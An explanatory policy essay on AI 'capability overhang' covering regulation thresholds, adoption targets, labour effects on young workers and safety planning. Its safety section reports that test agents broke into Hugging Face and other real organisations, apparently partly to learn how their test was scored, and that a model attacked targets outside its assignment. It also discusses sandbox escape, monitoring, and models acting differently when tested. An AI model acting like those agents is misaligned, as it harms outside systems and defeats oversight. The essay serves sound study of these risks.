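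The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and risky uses separately. Developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and doesn't pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose this risk, and their developers have further duties. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out that the American threshold is ten times higher and therefore covers fewer models. Analysts expect about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so even that threshold will soon cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

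The European system is better suited to an overhang. The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, based partly on the tools it can access and how many businesses use it. The code of practice for these models also calls for monitoring after release. Both measures can reveal changes that don't show up in a count of training operations.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, however much computing power went into training it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a similar approach. Such rules would cover an older model newly put to use in one of these areas, but the EU has delayed its duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

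| Rules | Who has duties | A new model | A new use of an old model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Model developers, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Covered | Partly covered by monitoring | In force |
| EU, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI in listed areas | Covered if used there | Covered if used there | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
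| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Covered | Partly covered by internal-risk summaries and incident reports | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Covered | Partly covered by internal-risk summaries and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Governments have therefore moved faster on rules for new models than on rules for new uses. That order makes sense if AI is limited by what models can do. If existing models have a lot of unused potential, the EU's delay gives firms at least a year to use them in hiring or lending without the delayed duties. The delay also makes adoption cheaper, which some of its supporters would consider its purpose.

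### Should governments push adoption?

If models can already do much more useful work than people give them, a government could raise output by helping people use them. Wider use could also give a country a strategic advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that in past technological revolutions, great powers gained more from spreading new technology through their economies than from inventing it first. If the same holds for AI, a country with slightly weaker models could overtake one that leaves better models unused.

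In August 2025, China's State Council called for new AI-powered devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. OpenAI's proposals to governments rely more on training and partnerships than on national targets.

An adoption target, like a survey that asks firms whether they use AI at all, doesn't measure whether AI helps. An office can meet the target by giving everyone a chatbot that saves no time. Officials who have to reach 90% may also push AI into work it does badly. In an early field experiment, Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but performed substantially worse than colleagues without it on tasks outside them.

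Suppose AI raises the value of work by 20% on tasks it can do, and lowers it by 30% on the rest because people trust its bad answers. Requiring staff to use it for everything helps only if more than 60% of their work is suitable. Letting staff choose would be better if they can tell which tasks are suitable, but the consultants often couldn't. Today's models can do far more than GPT-4, so the suitable share has probably risen, but workers still need to know which tasks AI can't do.

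Governments can avoid much of this risk by funding work that is useful with any model. Public bodies could clean up their records, publish tests on real administrative work, and train staff to check results. Lawmakers could also decide who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. For the insurer that wants AI to settle small claims, a clear rule might save more time than a subsidised subscription. If present models prove inadequate, the records and rules will still be useful for later ones, but most of the money spent on extra subscriptions will be lost.

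### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should focus on resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of a given ability keeps falling. Trying would also make everyone depend on a few companies, whose failures would then affect all of society.

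They use phishing, or sending fraudulent emails, to show where protection works best. A model asked to write a persuasive message usually cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but email filters and web browsers can check the link and the sender's address. These tools also protect people no matter what wrote the message, even if it was an open-weight model that no company controls.

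This argument gets stronger if there is a large overhang. Restrictions at release cannot stop people from finding new uses for models they already have, whereas a repaired software flaw stays repaired. Goemans and colleagues also cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a dangerous organism.

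The main reply is that building resilience takes time, and restrictions can provide some of it. A general improvement in models probably stays scarce for four to six months. If defenders can repair the most important software within three months, a restriction that gives them early access may prevent most of the damage. But if hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, the same restriction expires long before they are safe. Restrictions on new models also don't prevent dangerous uses of old ones.

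The case for restricting access is stronger where a single attack could be catastrophic, because society cannot learn from repeated small attacks as it does with phishing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it is on sale. They therefore want governments to examine models before release. But they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the danger also depends on practical obstacles, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

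### Planning for more than one future

Scenario exercises let a government prepare for several futures without choosing one. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 that treat AI's capability and the extent of its use as separate uncertainties. In one, capable but fairly narrow systems spread through firms and disrupt jobs. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and businesses struggle to use existing systems.

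The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They are useful for deciding which abilities to expect, but less useful for distinguishing between the two explanations of low use. Progress could stall while output keeps rising for years because firms are catching up with what models can already do, or it could accelerate inside a few companies while most offices hardly change.

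Sarma and colleagues list the speed of diffusion as one of three main questions on which experts disagree. (Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) People who expect rapid diffusion think that very capable AI could adapt to a firm's procedures and solve its own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, liability, physical infrastructure and political resistance. Sarma and colleagues think ordinary adoption figures may never settle the disagreement, because it is partly about systems much more capable than today's.

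They suggest using different evidence for different policies. Governments should base security rules on what models have demonstrated in tests, and support research continuously whatever they believe about the future. Labour policy can respond more to measured effects, provided the government has already prepared its response. A country could then prepare for both a dangerous new ability and slow economic change without contradicting itself.

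### When acting early is worth the risk

Suppose a government is considering a law that would require regular tests of models already on sale. The law is useful only if there is a large overhang, and the government puts the chance of that at p. If it acts early and there is no overhang, it wastes an amount c. If it waits and there is one, the delay costs L. Acting early has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L, so the government should act early if

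p > c ÷ (c + L)

With c = 1 and L = 9, this threshold is 10%, so a government that puts the probability of an overhang at only 30% should still act.

The result depends on estimates that are easy to get wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of unnecessary regulation tend to be spread out and hard to see. They include research that nobody attempts and compliance costs that large companies can afford more easily than start-ups. If the true waste is 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 31%. Conversely, anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify almost any rule. With L at 999 and c at 1, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

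Some preparation costs so little that these arguments hardly matter. Hiring people who can test models, for example, might waste only 0.1 if there is no overhang, which puts the threshold at about 1%. In practice it would waste even less, because the same people could test new models.

### Triggers and review dates

A government can also wait but decide in advance what evidence would make it act. Let q be the share of the loss from delay that this trigger would avoid, and a the chance of a false alarm if there is no overhang. Acting early is then better than waiting for the trigger if

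p > (1 − a)c ÷ [(1 − a)c + (1 − q)L]

If the trigger avoids two thirds of the loss and never gives a false alarm, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. A 20% chance of a false alarm lowers it to 21%, because waiting then risks some of the same waste as acting early. A trigger therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but only slightly if it is a poor one.

The value of q depends on how fast the government can respond. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, but the audits do not begin until January 2028, almost 18 months later. In that time, capability grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, and about sixfold if it doubles every seven. A trigger that only starts the process of writing a law might avoid just a ninth of the loss. Without false alarms, the threshold would then be 11%, almost the same as with no trigger. A trigger has to activate powers that the legislature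 has already granted to be worth waiting for.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. AI may soon meet the software condition. If METR's latest trend continues, the best models would go from one-week to three-week tasks in less than six months, at least where answers are easy to check.

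But Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any one of them. It is hard to know years ahead what threshold to set or what response will be suitable. A compromise would be a trigger that requires a regulator to decide within, say, 60 days whether to use its powers, and to publish its reasons. The triggers should be based on indicators that distinguish an overhang from limited capability.

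Review dates, by contrast, make early action less wasteful. Suppose a rule would otherwise last ten years, with half its cost in setup and half spread evenly over those years. If it expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it, the waste falls from 1 to 0.6 and the threshold from 10% to about 6%. But an expiry date can also reduce the rule's benefit, because companies may put less effort into complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

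Illinois chose a weaker form of review. From January 2029, a state agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law. The law stays in force unless the legislature amends it, so an outdated threshold could remain for years after the agency advises changing it.

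## What each scenario implies for jobs and labour policy

If capability is the limit, AI will probably take over work one task at a time. A model that drafts contracts well but negotiates badly changes part of a junior lawyer's job, and the rest changes only when a better model comes out. New models get plenty of publicity and firms take months to approve them, so workers and governments would usually have some warning.

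If there is a large overhang, existing models can already do much of the work in many jobs, and people still have those jobs because their employers haven't reorganised. Job losses could then start without a new model release. A recession, a cheaper competitor or a product that makes an old model easier to use might trigger them, and if the same event affected many employers, the losses would happen at about the same time.

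A single release could still affect many jobs at once if it made models reliable enough at something those jobs share, such as using ordinary office software. An overhang could also shrink slowly, because thousands of firms decide separately when to reorganise. Job losses would then cluster only if something made those firms reorganise at the same time, most obviously a recession.

### Why a recession could bring losses forward

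A firm loses less by reorganising when business is bad. In a good year, it loses output if it takes a tenth of its staff off production to redesign its work. If a recession has cut its orders by 10%, those staff would have had nothing to make, so the firm loses no sales. But recessions also make credit scarce, and a firm short of cash may put off buying AI software.

The best-known precedent is the loss of routine jobs in the United States. These jobs, such as factory and clerical work, follow set procedures, which makes them easier to automate. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that essentially all the losses came during economic downturns, and that total employment recovered slowly after recent recessions because the routine jobs didn't come back.

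Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan (2015) offer a partly different explanation in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*. Middle-skill jobs had long been more sensitive to recessions than other jobs, partly because many of them are in volatile industries. Heavy losses of these jobs in a recession therefore don't prove that firms used the downturn to automate.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 countries. They found that industries with more routine work had not recovered their jobs more slowly after recent recessions, so the American pattern may not apply elsewhere. That pattern is a reason to prepare for clustered losses from AI, but not a strong reason to expect them.

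### The same losses over ten years or two

Suppose AI eliminates 10 out of every 100 jobs. In the slow case, one job goes each year for ten years. In the fast case, five go each year for two years. Assume that half the displaced workers who are looking for a job find one each year. If x jobs disappear at the start of a year and f is the share of workers who find new posts, the number out of work at the end of year t is

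U(t) = (U(t − 1) + x) × (1 − f)

In the slow case this number rises to about 1 and stays there until the losses stop. In the fast case it reaches 3.75 after two years and then halves every year. The year-end figures add up to 10 years out of work in both cases, so speed alone makes unemployment more concentrated but doesn't increase the total.

Suppose employers have openings for at most two displaced workers per 100 jobs each year. This makes no difference in the slow case, where only about one worker per 100 jobs needs a new post each year. In the fast case, the number out of work rises to 6 per 100 jobs.

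| For every 100 jobs | Lost over ten years | Lost within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number out of work, no limit on openings | 1 | 3.75 |
| Peak number out of work, at most two openings a year | 1 | 6 |
| Total years out of work, no limit on openings | 10 | 10 |
| Total years out of work, at most two openings a year | 10 | 17 |

These rates are invented, and the example leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, which might come too late to help in the fast case. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026) uses American data since 1978 to separate employment at existing firms from the jobs that successive groups of new firms add.

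### The 19% gap among young workers

The most widely discussed evidence that AI already affects jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, using the 2023 task ratings that also underlie Anthropic's estimate of possible AI use.

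Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

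Young workers' employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. For young workers, the gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is about 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 after they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. They can't tell whether education is a separate cause or part of how AI has its effect, since models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach.

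The payroll firms may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the same comparison gives a difference of about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller difference is not distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, so the evidence is strongest for young office workers.

A separate study of government records, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of people aged 22–24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Again, the main cause was a fall in hiring.

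### Is remote work the cause?

Occupations that suit AI also tend to suit remote work, which became common only a couple of years before ChatGPT. Remote work can make young workers less attractive to employers, because beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

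Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Accounting for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only slightly, from about 18 points to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the conflicting results to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payrolls. The studies also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the role and the worker's history.

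The timing favours remote work as the explanation for at least the first part of the decline. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the junior share of hiring started falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But he also suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by splitting junior jobs into tasks that a machine can read. If so, both explanations could be partly right.

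### No spike in graduate unemployment

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the monthly American household survey for June, July and August 2026. They looked at people aged 22–25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

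The data showed no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment excludes graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching. Including them added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives the average for earlier summers since 2022 as between 6.3% and 7.8%.

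This result is compatible with the 19% gap. Total employment of people aged 22–25 in the payroll data fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed in the household survey. Unemployment figures would not show this harm, which could lower the graduate's pay for years.

### Why the data don't favour either scenario yet

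If capability is the limit, young people's employment should fall in steps, with each occupation declining after the release of a model that can do its tasks. If models can already do much more than firms use them for, the employment gap should keep widening as firms make fuller use of existing models, even if no better model comes out. The gap widened steadily from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. We would expect this increase in either scenario, because developers released better models throughout that year.

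The ratings were also fixed in 2023, so they can't show which jobs came within reach of AI only when reasoning models or coding agents arrived. A better test would date when a model first did each occupation's main tasks reliably, then check whether hiring fell soon afterwards or years later. A short delay would suggest that capability had been the limit, and a long one would suggest an overhang.

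Tucker's study found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, which neither scenario easily explains. The models of late 2022 could do far less than today's, and firms had not had time to reorganise around them. Some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but remote work or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom explains an immediate fall more easily.

Either scenario could also explain the lack of a gap among experienced workers. Models may lack the judgement that people gain from experience, which would be a limit of capability. Or firms may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to reorganise a senior one. In that case, some senior jobs could already be exposed, and a recession would lead firms to cut them.

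Research published since October hasn't resolved this. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra staff to do work that was described, at random, as either standardised or complex. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work was complex. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors.

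This fits a capability limit, at least as managers perceive it. They may be wrong about what current models can do, but their beliefs will affect hiring either way.

Rost and Stephany also cite two studies with weaker evidence of an effect on young workers. Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements across 110 economies fell for occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause of the decline.

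However, AI and a recession can cause job losses together if firms wait for a downturn to automate. A study that removes the effect of the recession may then remove some of the effect of AI too. Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, in the same recession, would be more informative.

### Which policies depend on the scenario

Governments have to choose labour policies before this evidence arrives. Some options are useful in both scenarios, while others are mostly bets on one.

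| Policy | If capability is the limit | If there is a large overhang | Bet or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance that expands automatically | Rarely needed, so cheap | Very valuable if losses cluster | Pays off in either |
| Wage insurance | Gets people back to work sooner | Protects income but adds few jobs | Pays off in either, more if losses are slow |
| Hiring support for young workers | Maintains the supply of experienced staff | Offsets a hiring freeze | Pays off in either, if well targeted |
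| Limits on automated dismissal | Catch errors by weak models | Catch errors as use spreads | Pay off in either, but save few jobs |
| Training in AI use | Little gain until models improve | Large gain in output | Bet on an overhang |
| Retraining for other work | Courses have time to adapt | Courses may fill up when losses start | Bet on slow losses |
| Lower taxes on labour, higher taxes on capital | Can save jobs where AI is barely cheaper | Saves few jobs and may slow adoption | Bet on the size of the losses and AI's cost |

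### Insurance against losing a job or a good wage

The law can expand unemployment insurance automatically by raising benefits, or extending how long people receive them, whenever unemployment rises quickly. The government wouldn't have to know whether AI caused the rise. In the example above, a rule that applies after a one-point rise within a year would never apply in the slow case, where unemployment rises by at most half a point a year. In the fast case with limited openings, it would apply in the first year, when unemployment rises by three points.

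More generous unemployment benefits can make people search less urgently for work. That matters less when jobs are scarce, because someone else will probably take any job they would have taken. The larger weakness is that unemployment insurance usually covers only people who have already had a job. If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring, many of the people affected will be graduates who don't qualify.

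*The Capability Overhang* (2026), a Global Governance Institute commentary, argues that governments should build safety nets for the extreme case. It compares a 14% chance of extremely rapid AI progress to a 14% chance that an aircraft will crash. The comparison is misleading because the economists who gave that estimate expected faster growth in that case, not a collapse. But insurance that costs little in normal years can be worth having even when the chance of disaster is much lower than 14%.

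When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference, usually for a limited time. If someone loses a $60,000 job and accepts one at $44,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay $8,000 a year. This makes people more willing to take the jobs available.

Suppose wage insurance raises the share of displaced workers who find a job each year from 50% to 60%. In the slow case, the total time out of work falls by a third, from 10 years to 6.7. In the fast case with limited openings, it falls only from 17 years to 16.3, because greater willingness to work doesn't create vacancies. The payments would still protect the income of those who found work.

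### Training for AI and for other jobs

Training people to use AI is worthwhile only if models can already do much more than workers use them for, though learning to check a model's answers is useful with any model.

Training workers to use AI may not protect their jobs, even if it makes them faster. A team that learns to do its work in half the time might produce more, or its employer might keep only half the team. Governments that promote AI training as a labour policy should therefore measure how many trainees still have jobs later, as well as how much faster they work.

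Retraining people for other occupations depends more on speed. If courses can take one worker per 100 jobs each year, they can keep up with the slow case. In the fast case, ten workers per 100 jobs need places within two years, and at that rate the last would start almost a decade after the first.

An overhang would help retraining in one way, because testers could identify many exposed jobs before the losses began. But few people will leave a good job to retrain because of a forecast. Choosing a new occupation is also risky if models improve quickly, because the new job may be as exposed as the old one by the end of a two-year course.

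### Getting young people hired

A payment to firms that hire young workers addresses the fall in hiring, where the evidence of harm is strongest. It also covers graduates whom unemployment insurance leaves out. It could help whether hiring fell because of AI or remote work, since the payment doesn't depend on the cause.

The main problem with hiring subsidies is that some of the money goes to hires firms would have made anyway. If firms would hire 90 young people without a subsidy and 100 with one, paying $5,000 per hire costs $500,000 and adds ten jobs, or $50,000 per extra job. Paying only for hires above last year's number would reduce the cost, though it would reward firms that happened to be growing.

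Hiring support may be worth more if AI capability stays limited, because firms would still need experienced workers in ten years, and those workers would first need junior jobs. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experts if AI does the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from. A single firm has little reason to solve this problem for others, because the workers it trains can leave for a rival.

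If remote work is the main cause, cheaper measures might be enough. Lambert and Schindler think firms can learn to supervise and teach beginners in remote teams, but say more dramatic policies would be needed if AI were the main cause. A government could require firms it supports to provide regular supervision, which would be useful in either case.

### Dismissal rules and taxes

Limits on automated dismissal would stop an employer from firing someone based on a software decision alone. They might require a manager to review the case and explain the reasons. This protects workers from a model's mistakes, whether the model is too weak for the task or in wider use than before. But it doesn't stop a manager from deciding that AI has made a job unnecessary, or help people whom firms never hire.

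Stronger rules could require long notice or high severance pay when a firm replaces staff with AI. These rules would spread clustered job losses over time, which the example suggests could reduce total unemployment. However, firms that expect dismissals to be expensive may hire even fewer people, which would hurt young workers most. It would also be hard to prove that AI caused a dismissal.

Taxes affect the choice between people and machines because many governments tax wages more heavily than software or equipment. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays a 15% payroll tax, for a total of $57,500. A firm would replace that worker with a $55,000 AI system, even though the system costs more than the wage. Cutting the tax to 5% would reduce the total to $52,500 and save the job.

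A tax cut can save a job only where AI is barely cheaper than the worker. If the system costs $10,000, no realistic cut will be enough, and the government will need to replace the $7,500 in tax it used to collect. Higher taxes on capital could raise that money, but they would also discourage the investment that firms need to make good use of existing models. A government could prepare the tax increase now and introduce it only if wages fell substantially as a share of national income.

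## What each scenario implies for safety planning

If hospitals and banks take years to adopt a new model, most of its benefits will take years to arrive, but some of its dangers can arrive much sooner. A criminal doesn't need to get legal approval or connect old databases, and may not mind if an attack fails nine times out of ten. A developer can use a model for its own research months before selling it. An autonomous agent can do damage during a test, before it has any customers.

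Benefits depend mostly on how many people use a model well, while the worst harms may depend on the few who adopt it fastest. If 1% of hospitals use a model well, patients get roughly 1% of the possible benefit, but the same share of the gangs that extort money from hospitals could use it to disrupt far more than 1% of hospitals. Slow adoption still protects against dangers that need widespread use, such as sudden mass unemployment or firms relying on faulty software for critical decisions.

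### Agents that reached real systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at OpenAI. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic models had got into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April.

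Slow adoption could not have prevented these incidents. But both companies had told the agents to practise hacking, so the incidents are better evidence of weak containment than of agents hacking without being told to. A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, run without OpenAI's hacking safeguards, is more worrying on the second point. TNW reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

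Problems also appeared in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some OpenAI staff used internally, and that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole tasks, then restored limited access. People learned what the model might do by using it for longer, as one would expect if ordinary testing leaves a lot undiscovered.

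### Arguments that a model can't do something

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For AI, the simplest such argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. For example, a developer tests whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, finds that it can't, and concludes that the model needs no special protection against that use.

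Concluding from a test that a model is safe assumes that testers have drawn out nearly everything the model can do, and that nobody will draw out much more before the next test. Both assumptions are reasonable if capability is the limit. If models have a lot of unused potential, either assumption could be false, and a model could become dangerous without any change to its weights.

Developers have known about this problem for years. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early company policies called for tests to elicit a model's full capabilities, usually before release, during training and after release. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs" and needed automated tests that could keep up.

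Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included an explicit safety margin. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months in case fine-tuning or tools had improved. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them before it became dangerous, with a margin equal to sixfold growth in effective compute.

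Just before the next test, a model could have grown almost fourfold, which would leave a margin of only

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

so any new elicitation method worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in compute could use up the rest. Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate of the gain from reasoning models was tenfold, which would have exceeded the full sixfold margin even for a model that Anthropic had tested the day before. Testing every three months could catch gains that built up gradually, but not one that arrived all at once.

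### What replaced the margins

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out plans for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

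A written assessment can account for new scaffolds or surprising behaviour that a fixed multiple of compute would miss, but it also gives a company more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Without the old pledge, Anthropic is no longer committed to stopping if it discovers that a model can do more than expected.

In September, OpenAI proposed a different approach that doesn't rest on the model being unable to do harm. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the approach's three parts: training that discourages harmful behaviour, containment in case the model misbehaves anyway, and monitoring in case the containment fails. Developers would also check whether models can tell when they are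 being tested, since a model that can might behave differently in real use.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, someone else at the company would write a report looking for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovered a security flaw that undermined the argument.

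These rules handle an overhang better than a single test does, because new evidence can stop a run at any time. But they cover only reinforcement learning, while many later gains in elicitation come from customers and outside programmers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Containment also depends on an inability argument, since a sandbox is secure only if the model can't find a way out. The Hugging Face incident convinced OpenAI not to rely on sandboxes alone. Having its own agents attack the sandboxes gives OpenAI better evidence than a fixed test, but failed attacks can't prove that escape is impossible.

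OpenAI went further in a later proposal, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from the Greek technology site InfoCom. The company wants common limits on capability that developers could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the other tests also missed those gains, a model could become much more dangerous while staying below the limit.

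### No second chance with open weights

When a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected from testing, the developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of this works once other people have copies of the weights, and those people can also train the model further to remove its refusals. An open-weight developer therefore has to judge what people might get out of a model over its whole useful life, not just until the next test.

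If better elicitation doubled what people can do with a model every 12 months, the developer would need an eightfold safety margin at release to cover three years of use. If capability is the limit, a good test and a small margin would be enough. This difference is why people who believe models have a lot of unused potential tend to worry more about open weights.

The margin can be smaller if defences improve or if attackers could already use something better. A three-year-old model that becomes slightly better at hacking adds little danger when stronger, newer models are widely available. Public weights also let independent researchers discover dangerous uses sooner, but the developer can respond only by warning people and holding back the next model.

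### The trial in which AI didn't help

Tests can also overstate danger. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some had access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. Models already did very well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

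If the groups were about equal in size, these figures mean that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would have failed to detect even a true doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

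The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable one with 2026 models. Its participants were beginners, so the results are weak evidence of what AI could do for a trained biologist with a working laboratory.

The result could have either of two explanations. The models may have lacked knowledge that isn't written down, such as how a healthy cell culture looks. Or they may have had the answers, but novices didn't know what to ask or which advice to trust. In the second case, a few weeks of practice or a better interface might have changed the result. A trial that added a group with expert training in using AI could distinguish between these explanations, and would be more useful for safety planning than another written test.

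### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During this period, defenders can repair software, install filters or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The useful part of the buffer starts only when defenders know about the capability:

usable buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders learn of it

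Suppose a frontier model gains a dangerous ability and comparable open-weight models arrive five months later. If the developer finds the ability on release day and warns the right people, they have five months to prepare. If nobody notices the ability until someone publishes a better scaffold four months after release, they have only one month. If that scaffold works just as well on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, they have no time to prepare.

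An overhang can therefore remove the buffer that defenders appear to have when open-weight models lag well behind closed ones. A chart of that lag shows when weaker models catch up, but not when people learn what any of the models can do. Two ways to recover the lost time are to spend more on elicitation before release and to tell defenders about abilities that appear during internal use. If the developer in the example found the ability two months before release and told defenders immediately, they would have seven months instead of five.

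This approach can produce false alarms. If a written test overstates what novices can do, governments may spend money on a danger that is still years away. That mistake is often acceptable, because better screening and repaired software remain useful. It is more serious if it keeps a valuable medical model from researchers.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

Some people argue that pausing AI training would increase the eventual danger, because chips and ideas would pile up and developers would use them all at once when the pause ended. This argument combines several kinds of overhang that behave differently.

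| What goes unused | During a pause on large training runs | When training resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Build up while manufacturers keep selling them | Allow a much larger run immediately |
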